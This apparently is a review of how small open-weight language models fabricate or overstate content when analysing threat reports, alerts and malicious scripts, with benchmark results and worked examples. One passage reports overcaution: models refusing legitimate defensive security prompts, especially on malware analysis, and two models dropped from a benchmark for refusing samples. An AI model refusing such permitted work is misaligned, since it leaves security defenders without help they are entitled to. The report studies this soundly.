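# Overconfidence and fabrication in small language models that analyse security information

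## What are small open-weight models asked to do with security information?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer a piece of writing. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training (also called parameters), so that anyone can download and run it. The small open-weight models in this report have up to about 20 billion parameters and can run on an organisation's own machines. Security teams use them to analyse material that arrives faster than people can read it, such as reports about attackers, server logs and malicious code. Some of the answers are wrong. A model may produce something that does not exist (fabrication) or state something real more firmly than the evidence allows (overconfidence).

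Security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' systems for intrusions, do much of this work. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts by people who discuss such work in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*. Of the 325 posts that described a use for language models, 43% concerned alerts and incident response, 27% scripts and search queries, and 26% reports and documentation. Reliability came up in 58 posts, 55 of them negative. Most of the posts concern hosted products such as ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of what the work is than of how small models handle it.

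### Four tasks

Threat reports are articles in which a security company or agency describes an attack campaign. A model may be asked to extract the actors, vulnerabilities and techniques from a report as structured data. For example, a report might say that a group called Copper Finch emailed malicious attachments to its targets and then broke into a web server through CVE-2021-44228. The correct output lists the actor (Copper Finch), the vulnerability (CVE-2021-44228) and two techniques, T1566.001 (the emailed attachments) and T1190 (the web server break-in).

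Those codes come from two public catalogues. A CVE identifier refers to one known software flaw and consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. This one belongs to a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. Any string in this format looks like a real identifier, so the only way to check that it exists is to look it up. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the other catalogue, ATT&CK, which describes what attackers do. Its tactics are attackers' aims and its techniques are ways of achieving them. For example, the technique T1566.001 is a malicious email attachment, and T1190 is the exploitation of an internet-facing system. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a port scan, in which an attacker tries a machine's network ports to see which are open, and classifies it under the tactic Reconnaissance, TA0043.

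A security team may ask a model to extract indicators of compromise (IOCs) from a malicious script. These are traces that help defenders recognise the same attack elsewhere, such as web addresses, domains, IP addresses and file paths. For example, a script might join the fragments "http://upd", "ates.example.net" and "/p.exe" and download the file at the resulting address. The model should output the full address, http://updates.example.net/p.exe, and its domain. Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 634 real scripts for *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* and sorted their indicators by how hard they are to recover. The easiest appear in the code as plain text, others require a standard step such as joining or decoding strings, and the hardest require following logic specific to that script.

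Alerts are the most common input. A central system collects an organisation's logs, compares them with detection rules and raises an alert when a rule matches. Someone then has to judge whether the alert is real. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave models an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", together with 30 minutes of logs from a web server. Each model chose searches to run on the logs, summarised the results, and then either returned a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asked for one more round of searching.

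The last task is summarising incidents for people who will never see the logs. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied summaries for stakeholders, auditors and legal experts at Google. An analyst's notes might read: 02:14, login from an unknown address; 02:31, customer table packed into an archive; 03:05, account disabled. A sound summary for managers would be: "An outsider used an employee's account for about fifty minutes and gathered customer data into one file. We do not yet know whether the file left our network." Reporting the data as stolen would go beyond the notes. Google (2024) had reported that generative AI let its staff write incident summaries 51% faster and improved their quality. According to *DeepFaith* (2026), however, the 2025 study found that fully automatic summaries often left out key details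 and introduced factual errors, while summaries made with a person involved were more reliable.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers score these outputs against gold labels, the reference answers they treat as correct. Experts usually write these labels. For the script collection, two security experts worked through the code by hand and kept only indicators that can be determined from the script alone.

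Suppose the gold labels for a script contain 10 indicators and a model lists 8, of which 6 match. The 6 matches are true positives, the 2 extra entries are false positives, and the 4 indicators the model missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of the model's list that is correct, 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of the gold labels that the model found, 6 out of 10, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is about 67% here.

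In alert triage, a true positive is an alert caused by a real attack, a false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a real attack that a model closes as benign.

A model can have high recall and low precision, or the reverse. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), models that sorted articles by their relevance to threat research often had recall above 90% but precision typically below 40%, so they kept nearly all the relevant articles along with many irrelevant ones. *STINER* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for models that extracted names and other details from posts on X without task-specific training, with precision of 86–89% and recall of 16–45%. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. Precision also does not distinguish a made-up entry from a real one that does not belong on the list.

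### Why organisations run the models themselves

Confidentiality is the most common reason given for using small open-weight models. Logs and incident records contain names, addresses, credentials and details of an organisation's weak points. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* that privacy, compliance and data-residency duties make it impractical for many enterprises to send such data to an outside service. Thirty-one of the Reddit posts raised the danger of leaking data through a language model, and some practitioners described employers who block public models outright. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) draws the same conclusion from a military-intelligence case, where operational security could rule out cloud services.

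Cost is a weaker argument for small open-weight models than it was. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) puts the price of investigating one alert with GPT-4.1, a hosted model from OpenAI, at between $0.016 and $0.109, depending on the method, or $80 to $545 a day for 5,000 alerts. Eilertsen and colleagues ran 100 investigations in under an hour on one consumer graphics card, with local models of 27 and 30 billion parameters. But hosted prices have fallen, and local models also need hardware and people to maintain it, which cost money. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) paid 51 cents at list prices to run the small GPT-OSS-20B through 50 tasks. GPT-5.6-luna, a closed model, cost at least 28 cents and scored twice as high.

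Models also refuse some legitimate security requests. A defender who asks how a piece of malware survives a reboot uses much the same words as an attacker would. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate prompts from a student cyber defence competition. The models refused 12.2% of all prompts and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that stated the user's authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. These models date from 2024, but newer ones also refuse. Kim and colleagues had to drop Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 from their comparison because both refused the malware samples. Running an open model locally reduces the risk of refusal but does not remove it, since Llama also refused some prompts.

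### How well the small models do

The strongest case for small models is CyberPal 2.0, a set of four models built by Levi and colleagues at IBM. They further trained open models of 4, 8, 14 and 20 billion parameters on security questions with worked, evidence-backed answers. Experts set the format for each type of answer. The table compares each CyberPal model with the ordinary release of the model it was built from. The last two columns show results from a multiple-choice test in which the model reads a threat report and picks the matching ATT&CK technique.

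| Parameters | Ordinary model, average of nine tests | CyberPal 2.0, average of nine tests | Ordinary model, report to technique | CyberPal 2.0, report to technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 65.19 | 72.68 | 74.00% | 82.75% |
| 8 billion | 65.93 | 80.37 | 74.00% | 78.25% |
| 14 billion | 69.59 | 81.76 | 79.25% | 85.25% |
| 20 billion | 70.87 | 80.33 | 76.75% | 79.50% |

The 20-billion-parameter model scored 87.4% on a test of matching known vulnerabilities to the type of programming weakness behind them. That put it ahead of GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Google's Sec-Gemini v1, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The gains over the ordinary models are large and come from training data rather than size. However, multiple-choice questions make a model look less prone to fabrication than it is, because it chooses from listed options and has little opportunity to invent a technique.

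A small model that does well on multiple-choice questions can do much worse on an open-ended task. GPT-OSS-20B, the base of the 20-billion-parameter CyberPal model, picked the right technique 76.75% of the time in the table above. Garg and colleagues had the same GPT-OSS-20B find a relevant report, search live logs and write a working detection rule. It came last of 26 models, scoring 0.27 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best open-weight model scored 0.74. Its F1 for the techniques it attached to its rules was 0.06, partly because a rule without any technique label scored zero. The task is also much longer than a multiple-choice question. Size alone does not explain the result, since Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with only slightly more than 20 billion parameters, scored 0.68 overall, level with the closed GPT-5.6-sol.

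Finding indicators in scripts is even harder. The three models of about 8 billion parameters that Kim and colleagues tested had F1 scores between 21.8 and 28.7, compared with 65.4 for the best hosted model. One of them, Ministral3-8B, found 78.7% of the indicators that appeared in the code as plain text, but only 2.8% of those that required following the script's logic. Its overall precision was 24.3%, so about three of every four indicators it listed were wrong.

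The most direct comparison of local and commercial models on security incidents also has the least evidence behind it. *On-Premise SLMs vs. Commercial LLMs* (Almeida, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2025) asked open models to sort 24 anonymised incidents into 12 categories, using labels from two specialists. Models with 7 to 12 billion parameters averaged about 53% accuracy with the best style of prompt, and a group of mostly larger models, up to 70 billion, averaged 61.7%. The paper compares these figures with accuracies above 90% for commercial models, but those come from an earlier study of 194 records. With 24 incidents, a single answer changes a model's score by more than four percentage points. The large effect of the prompt is a safer finding, since the small models fell to 18.9% when told to test hypotheses about each category.

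Performance in alert triage also depends on training. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labelled alerts from a simulated company network. The model closed 36% of real attack alerts as benign when tested on kinds of attack absent from its training. A second pass over the training data cut this share to 13%, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct verdicts, raised it to between 43% and 86%.

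### An example report

The following incident report is invented, as is the company in it.

> On 9 March 2026 an intruder entered Ostrell Freight's network through its Citrix remote-access gateway. The intruder ran a script that downloaded a program from updates.example.net and copied customer records. Investigators have not determined which flaw in the gateway the intruder used. In 2023 a different group broke into the same gateway through CVE-2023-3519, which Ostrell patched that year.

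Suppose an analyst asks a model which vulnerability the intruder exploited in March 2026. The correct answer is that the report does not identify one.

One wrong answer is "CVE-2026-99417". The identifier has the correct format and a plausible year, but it does not appear in the report or, we assume for this example, in the public catalogue, so anyone who looks it up can find the error in seconds.

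Another wrong answer is "CVE-2023-3519". That flaw is real and affects this type of gateway, but the report mentions it only in connection with an earlier break-in. The answer passes both a catalogue lookup and a text search of the report. To catch the error, someone has to read the last two sentences and notice that they describe different events.

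## What is the difference between fabrication and overconfidence?

Fabrication concerns where an answer comes from, while overconfidence concerns how firmly the model states it. Of the two wrong answers about Ostrell Freight, CVE-2026-99417 does not exist, but CVE-2023-3519 appears in the last sentence of the incident report. The model could present either identifier as a certainty or as a guess, so fabrication and overconfidence need separate tests.

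### Fabrication

Fabrication is content, such as an identifier, name, number, quotation or event, that has no basis in the source supplied or in the world. To find it, an evaluator splits an answer into single claims and tries to trace each one to the source, the prompt or a public registry such as the CVE catalogue. For example, a model might summarise an incident report as "The intruder entered through the Citrix gateway, exploited CVE-2026-99417 and copied customer records." The report mentions the entry and the copying, but the identifier is in neither the report nor the catalogue, so one of the three claims is fabricated. The evaluator can judge this without seeing any other answer or knowing how confident the model was.

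Many wrong answers involve no fabrication. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) distinguish the two in computer code by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair a program without changing what it is grounded in. A sorting program with a wrong boundary passes this test, because the algorithm is real and correcting the boundary fixes the program. A program that imports torchtext.secure_tokenizers fails, because no such module exists and the debugger would have to replace the import. The same test works on the Ostrell answers. Moving CVE-2023-3519 to the 2023 break-in makes the statement true, but no rearrangement can correct CVE-2026-99417.

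Misplaced identifiers also get past the automatic checks in working systems. *CortexCTI* (2026), which describes a system that turns threat reports into a database for AI agents, reports that errors of meaning passed the system's validation whenever the quoted text and the identifier were both real.

### Overconfidence and overclaiming

A model is overconfident if its stated confidence across a set of answers is higher than the share that are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives 90% confidence each time. Its confidence matches its accuracy if 90 answers are right, but it is overconfident by 30 percentage points if only 60 are. A single wrong answer at 90% confidence doesn't show whether the model is overconfident, because even a model whose confidence matches its accuracy would get about 10 of the 100 wrong.

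A single answer can still show overclaiming, which is wording or a score stronger than the evidence supports. "The intruder exploited CVE-2023-3519" overclaims, because investigators have not determined which flaw the intruder used. Even a claim that turns out to be correct is an overclaim if it goes beyond the evidence. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) describes overclaims as statements that exaggerate scope, exclusivity or certainty, and treats them separately from false citations and claims that no trustworthy source supports. In the Ostrell case, "This group attacks freight companies" would exaggerate scope, because it is based on one victim.

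Confidence also takes several forms, which don't always match. It can show in a model's wording, in the percentage it gives when asked, or in how consistently it gives the same answer across repeated runs. Developers with access to the weights can also see the probability the model assigned to each word. Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared models trained further on scientific papers with the general models they came from. The scientific models assigned lower probabilities to their own text but wrote more assertively. Anyone who calls a model overconfident therefore has to say which kind of confidence they measured.

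### Two separate axes

The table sorts four possible answers about the March 2026 break-in.

| | Hedged | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Traceable** | "The intruder may have used CVE-2023-3519, the flaw behind the 2023 break-in." | "The intruder exploited CVE-2023-3519." |
| **Invented** | "The intruder may have used CVE-2026-99417." | "The intruder exploited CVE-2026-99417." |

None of these is a good answer, because the report does not identify the flaw. The hedged, traceable answer does the least harm, but it should add that Ostrell patched that flaw in 2023. Adding "may have" to the invented identifier softens the claim, though an analyst who follows it up will still look for an entry that does not exist.

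Language models fabricate both with and without a warning. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, 270 impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that was never published. In 66% of the responses that contained ungrounded content, the model presented it with no caveat. In another 19%, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In most of the rest, the model solved a different task without saying so. These shares are rough, because the language model that sorted the responses matched human labels for this classification only 67% of the time. The share with a warning was 4% for two older models with 7 billion parameters and 29% for the three models that hallucinated least.

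An invented answer can also have a very high confidence score. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi data protection law and the European Union's GDPR. The citations it classed as fabricated had a mean stated confidence of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for correct responses. Some of them were real article numbers attached to the wrong question, so the paper's category is broader than fabrication as defined above. Even so, labelling each error as only fabrication or only overconfidence would leave out either the wrong citation or the high confidence.

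Assertive wording also appears to be statistically unrelated to accuracy. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored about 15,000 paragraphs written by six models and found no correlation between assertive language and any of their other measures, including support from sources and the validity of citations. They scored the wording with an automatic tool, and the paragraphs were about scientific concepts, so the result may not carry over exactly to threat reports.

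*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed classifying errors by whether the model was certain and whether it had the relevant knowledge. It tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions, asked first directly and then in other wordings. Some models reliably answered a direct question correctly but gave a wrong answer with high certainty when it was reworded. Altering the models' internal activations corrected up to 22% of the errors where the knowledge was present and less than 8% where it was absent, which suggests that the two groups differ. But knowing that a model has the relevant knowledge doesn't establish where a particular answer came from. A model might invent an identifier for a flaw even though it gives the real one when the question is worded differently.

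### What "hallucination" means

Most writing on the subject uses one word, hallucination, for both fabrication and overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". That definition covers confidence and truth, but not where the content came from. It suits the paper's argument that common tests reward guessing. The paper's leading example is a request for Kalai's birthday, which told the model to answer only if it knew. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each date was both a fabrication and an overclaim. When a model has no source to read and the honest answer is "I don't know", the two failures usually occur together, and using one word for both does little harm. One word is inadequate when the model has a document to read, because the model can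 then be confidently wrong about something the document does contain.

Security writers also use "hallucination" to cover both fabrication and overconfidence. *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026) defines hallucinations as "confident but incorrect outputs such as fabricated CVE identifiers". This definition refers to how confident the output is, but its example is about where the output came from. A security team using it to test for hallucinations would not know whether to look up identifiers or collect confidence scores.

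In an older usage, "hallucination" means output that is unfaithful to its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this usage to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Researchers on summarisation then applied the word to anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. They call a statement intrinsic if it contradicts the document and extrinsic if the document can neither confirm nor refute it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a contradiction in which an article reports the approval of an Ebola vaccine and the summary says the regulator rejected it. Faithfulness to the source is the right standard for an incident summary that auditors will compare with the analyst's notes.

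Once people began to use models without a source, hallucination also came to mean a statement that is false in the world. *HAD* (2025) divides such statements into those that contradict established knowledge and those that are fabricated, which no reliable source can confirm. Truth in the world is the natural standard for judging how severe a known vulnerability is, but it works badly for an open investigation, where nobody yet knows what is true.

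The next table applies the three usages to the Ostrell report. The third answer is true, but the report does not mention it.

| Answer | Unfaithful to the source? | False in the world? | Overconfident, plausible falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The intruder exploited CVE-2026-99417." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The intruder exploited CVE-2023-3519." | Yes | Unknown until the investigation ends | Only if it proves false |
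| "CVE-2023-3519 lets attackers run code without logging in." | Yes, as an addition | No | No |
| "The intruder may have used CVE-2026-99417." | Yes | Yes, no such identifier exists | Doubtful, since it is hedged |

Some researchers avoid the confusion by giving truth and grounding different names. *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does the same, explaining that judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas hallucination can be judged against the evidence the model should have used. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) use the training data to distinguish facts that a model probably recalled wrongly, facts that were already wrong in the data, and fabrications. This classification is close to one based on provenance, but an organisation that downloads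 a model can seldom search its training data, although it can search the source, the prompt and public registries.

Liu and colleagues offer the most useful way to compare these usages. They argue that anyone who uses the term hallucination should state what counts as true, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address, but a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This answer is correct when judged against the real world, but counts as a hallucination if the passage is the authority.

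They also separate confidence from truth, and hold that "X is true" and "X is likely true" must remain different claims. If a model has learned to sound sure while uncertain, they attribute this to its incentives and do not count it as hallucination. They argue against the view that hallucination is mainly a matter of calibration, using the example of an agent that has missed the "Submit" button on a web page. The agent may avoid a false statement by admitting that it is unsure how to continue, but it still cannot finish the task. The example shows that better confidence and better reading are separate improvements, though it does not refute Kalai and colleagues, who discuss false statements rather than unfinished tasks.

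### Hard cases

A prompt often includes sample output to show the format, and a model may copy the sample into its answer. Kim and colleagues, who tested models on malicious scripts, call this a prompt echo. In their example, a model reports cdn.example.test, an address the researchers wrote in the instructions, as an indicator found in the malware. This strictly meets the definition of fabrication, because the address is neither in the script nor a real site, although it can be traced to the prompt. Kim and colleagues class prompt echoes as errors with no trace in the script, but count them separately from addresses such as downprofits.ru, which appear in neither the script nor the prompt. The separate count is sensible because a developer can remove prompt echoes by comparing the output with the prompt, whereas no ready-made list exists for checking the other kind.

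Copying errors also make it harder to count invented answers. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a script contains 24sports.ca and a model reports sports.ca. A program that looks for exact matches of full addresses would class this answer as invented, but Kim and colleagues class it as traceable because the model cut a real indicator short.

*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) uses the term "background mention" for a real CVE identifier tied to the wrong incident. Qian checks whether the report mentions each extracted item, whether the item belongs to the incident in question, and whether the stated relation is right. CVE-2023-3519 is not a fabrication, because the report mentions it, but it does not belong to this incident. The firm version of the answer does overclaim, but the underlying error is that the model attached a flaw from 2023 to a break-in from 2026. Adding "possibly"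 would improve the wording without correcting that error.

A model can overclaim even when its answer is right. Suppose the report read "The intruder possibly belonged to Copper Finch" and the model answered "Copper Finch carried out the attack." The name comes from the report, and later evidence may confirm it. If the gold label is just "Copper Finch", the answer earns full marks even though it dropped "possibly". Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found the same problem when they tested AI tools on documents about the American legal dispute over TikTok. A senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. Without the "possibly", a security team might publicly blame a group that it otherwise wouldn't.

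An answer can also be true in substance but rest on invented support. A model might correctly write that Ostrell patched CVE-2023-3519 in 2023 and then add that Ostrell's head of security said, "We closed the hole within days." Checking each claim separately shows that the patch is traceable to the report, while the quotation is fabricated because it appears nowhere in the report. *HAD* calls this fictional attribution, a category that covers unverifiable claims and quotes about real people or things.

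However, a quotation that can't be found in the source was not necessarily invented. Qian checked whether the source text contained the evidence that models gave for each item they extracted. At the strictest threshold, only 24% to 40% of the evidence matched, depending on the model, mainly because the wording differed. For example, a model would give the catalogue's name for a technique, "Spearphishing Link", where the report described a malicious hyperlink in an email attachment.

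Sometimes a correct answer is counted as wrong only because the gold labels are narrower than the question. This is called a gold-scope gap. Suppose an analyst asks for every vulnerability that the Ostrell report mentions, but the gold labels list only those exploited in March 2026. If the model correctly answers CVE-2023-3519, the scorer counts a false positive. The same identifier was an error when the question was about the March break-in.

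The rule for matching answers to labels can similarly create apparent errors. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, consider a model that extracts "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike" when the label is "APT29 deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon". (APT29 is a hacking group, and Cobalt Strike is an attack tool.) Whether that answer counts as correct depends on the rule. When they scored the same set of answers under different rules, the F1 score ranged from 0.16 to 0.70.

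The last case is a lucky guess. Suppose a model names a real Citrix flaw that the report never mentions, and investigators later confirm that the intruder used it. The identifier is not fabricated, because it is in the public catalogue. Kalai and colleagues would not call the answer a hallucination, because it is true. But the report does not support it, and if the model stated it as fact, it was an overclaim when the analyst read it. The analyst had no way to tell it from a wrong guess.

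### Does little fabrication mean overconfidence?

Some errors may be neither invented nor overconfident, but Hagar and colleagues roughly treat those that are not invented as overconfidence. They collected 40 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, and 12 contained at least one hallucination. Most errors involved no invented entities or numbers, and the researchers called the dominant pattern "interpretive overconfidence".

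The observation about wording is useful, but the study did not measure confidence. One author annotated all the responses, and nobody compared stated confidence with accuracy. The study describes overclaiming, some of which is also fabrication. For example, the tools described articles as "written for a general audience" with no basis in the documents. In one response, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the source it cited. Several responses contained made-up quotations. Counting only invented names and numbers would understate how often the tools fabricated content.

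Hakim and Song published a log that could mislead a reader in the same direction, by suggesting little fabrication and a great deal of overconfidence. Their software extracts statements from threat reports and checks each one against fixed rules. Over 149 reports, the rules triggered 1,069 actions, of which 1.4% were labelled "hallucinated entity" and 67% "confidence lowered". The software usually lowers a score because the cited sentence supports the statement only in part, so the 67% is not a direct measure of overconfidence. Hakim and Song also warn that the log counts actions, not errors. For instance, the rules flagged 75 wrong entity types, but 600 entity types disagreed with the gold labels. Hakim and Song did not test whether the flags correspond to any probability of being correct.

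A model can also make errors without inventing anything. It may misread or misclassify what is in the text. *CortexCTI* reviewed its model's false positives by hand and found that most of the wrongly extracted items had been given the wrong type. More than half of the wrongly assigned techniques were mix-ups between closely related entries in the ATT&CK catalogue, such as a malicious attachment and a malicious link. A model may also take a real item from the wrong context, like the flaw from 2023, or be marked wrong for a good answer that the labels leave out. In Qian's sample of threat reports, wrong context and narrow labels together accounted for most of the apparent errors, while content with no support in the text accounted for only about 1%. A model can make any of these errors with high or low confidence.

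Sorting a model's errors by type cannot show whether the model is overconfident. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both get the same 80 right and make identical errors on the other 20, one of which contains invented content. One model states 80% confidence in every answer and the other states 99%. The first is not overconfident on this set, while the second is overconfident by 19 percentage points.

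Measuring overconfidence requires confidence scores for right answers as well as wrong ones. In a set of only wrong answers, accuracy is zero, so any stated confidence above zero, even 10%, would be too high, and every model would look overconfident.

Qian did measure confidence separately, across right and wrong answers. The models' average stated confidence was above 80%, while at most 32% of the extracted items matched the gold labels. Narrow labels could have exaggerated that gap by counting good answers as errors, so Qian recalculated it on a sample with corrected labels. Confidence based on repeated runs then came closer to accuracy in five of six groups, but the stated percentages were still overconfident. Other language models, not people, supplied the corrected labels, but the comparison of confidence with accuracy is still direct evidence of overconfidence. That evidence would hold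 even if many more of the errors had been fabrications.

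## How often do small models invent content when the source is in front of them?

How often small models invent content depends on how hard the source is to read. Small models that extract indicators from malicious scripts can find most of the addresses written in plain text. When a script disguises an address, they often list a different one, in many cases copied from the examples in their instructions. An evaluator therefore has to trace each wrong answer before counting it as invented.

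### Tracing a string to its origin

A provenance check looks for the origin of every string in an answer. For example, a script might join "http://upd", "ates.example.net" and "/p.exe" to form a download address, and a model might list four indicators: "HTTP://updates.example.net/p.exe", "update.example.net", "cdn.example.test" and "invoice-sync.example.org". The check has five steps.

1. Normalise each string, which means putting it in a standard form. Here the only change is to write "HTTP" in lower case.
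2. Search the script. None of the four strings appears in the code as written.
3. Search the prompt. This finds cdn.example.test, which the instructions gave as an example.
4. Decode the script by standard methods, such as joining strings, and search again, allowing for small differences. Joining the fragments produces the first address in full. The second string is one letter short of the real domain.
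5. Label whatever is left as untraceable. Only invoice-sync.example.org remains.

The evaluator has to decide how small a difference must be for an altered string to count as a near match. Kim and colleagues, who tested models on malicious scripts, accept a string if, for example, it is at least 90% similar to a labelled indicator and at most three single-character changes away. They set these limits using errors from a model that was not part of the test. Moving the similarity limits by five percentage points changed the category of at most 2% of the errors.

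A lenient search can match an invented string to unrelated text in the source, so it gives only a lower bound on fabrication. For example, if a model invents the file name a.exe and the script contains data.exe, a search for a.exe succeeds and the check labels the invention as traceable. A search that allows near matches can also miss an invented domain that resembles a real one. Qian deliberately used a lenient search on threat reports and treats the resulting share of unsupported strings as a minimum.

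Finding a string in the source also proves little about the sentence around it. For example, a check that searches the source for the domain would accept "The program at updates.example.net steals passwords" even if the model had made up the part about passwords.

However, a string that cannot be traced to the script may still be correct. The decoder that Kim and colleagues built can join, reverse and decode strings, but it does not follow a script's own logic. It cannot recover 1,230 (48%) of the 2,580 indicators in their gold labels. If a model worked out one of these correctly, no search of the script would find it. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing answers with the gold labels first. A security team with a new script has no gold labels, so its check would flag these correct answers along with invented ones.

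Even with labels, some cases stay unclear, because a model may start decoding a real address, make a mistake halfway and produce a string that looks just like a guess. The number of untraceable strings is therefore a lower bound on fabrication only if someone has confirmed that the model invented those strings.

### Indicators in malicious scripts

Of the 634 scripts that Kim and colleagues collected for SCRIPTIOC-BENCH, 383 are JavaScript files from 2015 to 2017, and 251 are JavaScript, PowerShell and VBScript files gathered between November 2025 and March 2026. The two security experts who wrote the gold labels studied 32 scripts to draft their rules, labelled another 32 separately, and settled their disagreements before labelling the rest. They used reports from four malware analysis services only as a cross-check, because such reports often include addresses that appear only when the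 malware runs.

Kim and colleagues tested ten models. Three have about 8 billion parameters, four are larger open-weight models with up to 480 billion, and three are hosted models from Google and OpenAI. The next table shows what share of the indicators four of these models each found. The columns are ordered from indicators in plain text to those that require following the script's logic.

| Model | Plain text | One joining or reordering step | One decoding step | Two steps | Script's own logic |
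|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.9% | 27.8% | 16.5% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Ministral3-8B | 78.7% | 33.0% | 16.5% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 88.2% | 68.3% | 63.5% | 54.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 91.7% | 90.9% | 82.4% | 69.9% | 35.4% |

The small models fall behind when they have to change a string in any way. Joining two pieces of text is easy for a conventional program, but Qwen3-8B found only 27.8% of the indicators that required one such step.

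The small models also could not always process a whole script at once. The recent JavaScript files average about 326,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), roughly ten times Qwen3-8B's limit. The test software split long scripts into parts, had the model write notes on each part and then had it combine the notes. Some wrong entries may therefore come from poor notes rather than from misreading the code.

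### Ten kinds of wrong entry

Kim and colleagues assign every false positive to one of ten categories by applying fixed rules in a fixed order. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Traceable to the script? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | A correct value listed as the wrong type | 1.2.3.4 listed as a domain | Yes |
| Normalisation error | A malformed version of a correct value | htps:/a.co for https://a.co | Yes |
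| Granularity | The right address with too much or too little detail | a.b.com/x for a.b.com/x/y | Yes |
| Near-copy | A correct value with characters cut or changed | sports.ca for 24sports.ca | Yes |
| Benign shared service | A legitimate site that the script uses | ifconfig.me/ip | Yes |
| Source non-IOC | Text from the script that is not an indicator | fileserver | Yes |
| Prompt echo | An example from the instructions | cdn.example.test | No |
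| Generic placeholder | A stock value, such as a private address | 192.168.1.1 | No |
| Ungrounded invalid | A malformed string with no known origin | maa1 | No |
| Unattributed | A specific, valid-looking value with no known origin | downprofits.ru | No |

Prompt echoes come from the instructions, so only the generic placeholders, invalid strings and unattributed values could be inventions. Unattributed values are the hardest to interpret because some are failed attempts to decode something real.

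Some false positives result more from the labelling rules than from the model misreading the source. Attackers often store malicious files on legitimate services such as Telegram. The experts labelled the file's full address as an indicator but not the service's domain, because the attacker does not control the domain. A model that lists both gets one true positive and one false positive.

Low precision is therefore weak evidence of invention. Kim and colleagues also ran three conventional programs that search code for strings shaped like indicators. These programs can only copy or decode what the script contains. The most precise, URLExtract, had a precision of 24.9%, compared with 24.3% for Ministral3-8B and 31.3% for Qwen3-8B. Unlike URLExtract's errors, many of the two models' wrong entries had no basis in the script.

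### Copying from the instructions

Prompt echoes dominate the false positives of Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B. They occur mostly where a model has missed an indicator that requires following the script's logic, and less often where it has missed one in plain text. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut, in which a model that cannot recover the real address reuses one from the prompt. The models did not have to name an address, because the instructions allowed them to mark a type of indicator as "suspected" if the evidence was strong but decoding had produced no definite value.

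Unlike the other two models, Gemma4-8B listed very few indicators. Its precision was 50.8% and its recall 13.9%. These rates imply about 350 wrong entries, compared with about 1,500 for Qwen3-8B and well over 2,000 for Ministral3-8B. A team that judged the three models only by how much they made up would choose Gemma4-8B, although it found the fewest indicators. Even if every indicator it found had been in plain text, it would still have missed more than half of the plain-text indicators.

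Larger models copy from the prompt less. Prompt echoes made up 53% of the false positives from Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, and about 8% of those from Qwen3-Coder-480B. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to size. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in design and release date, so size may not be the only cause.

However, the larger model was no more precise than the 80-billion-parameter model (51.9% versus 52.5%). Copied examples made up about 4% of what the larger model listed, compared with about a quarter for the smaller one. The larger model instead produced more addresses with the wrong level of detail and more unattributed values.

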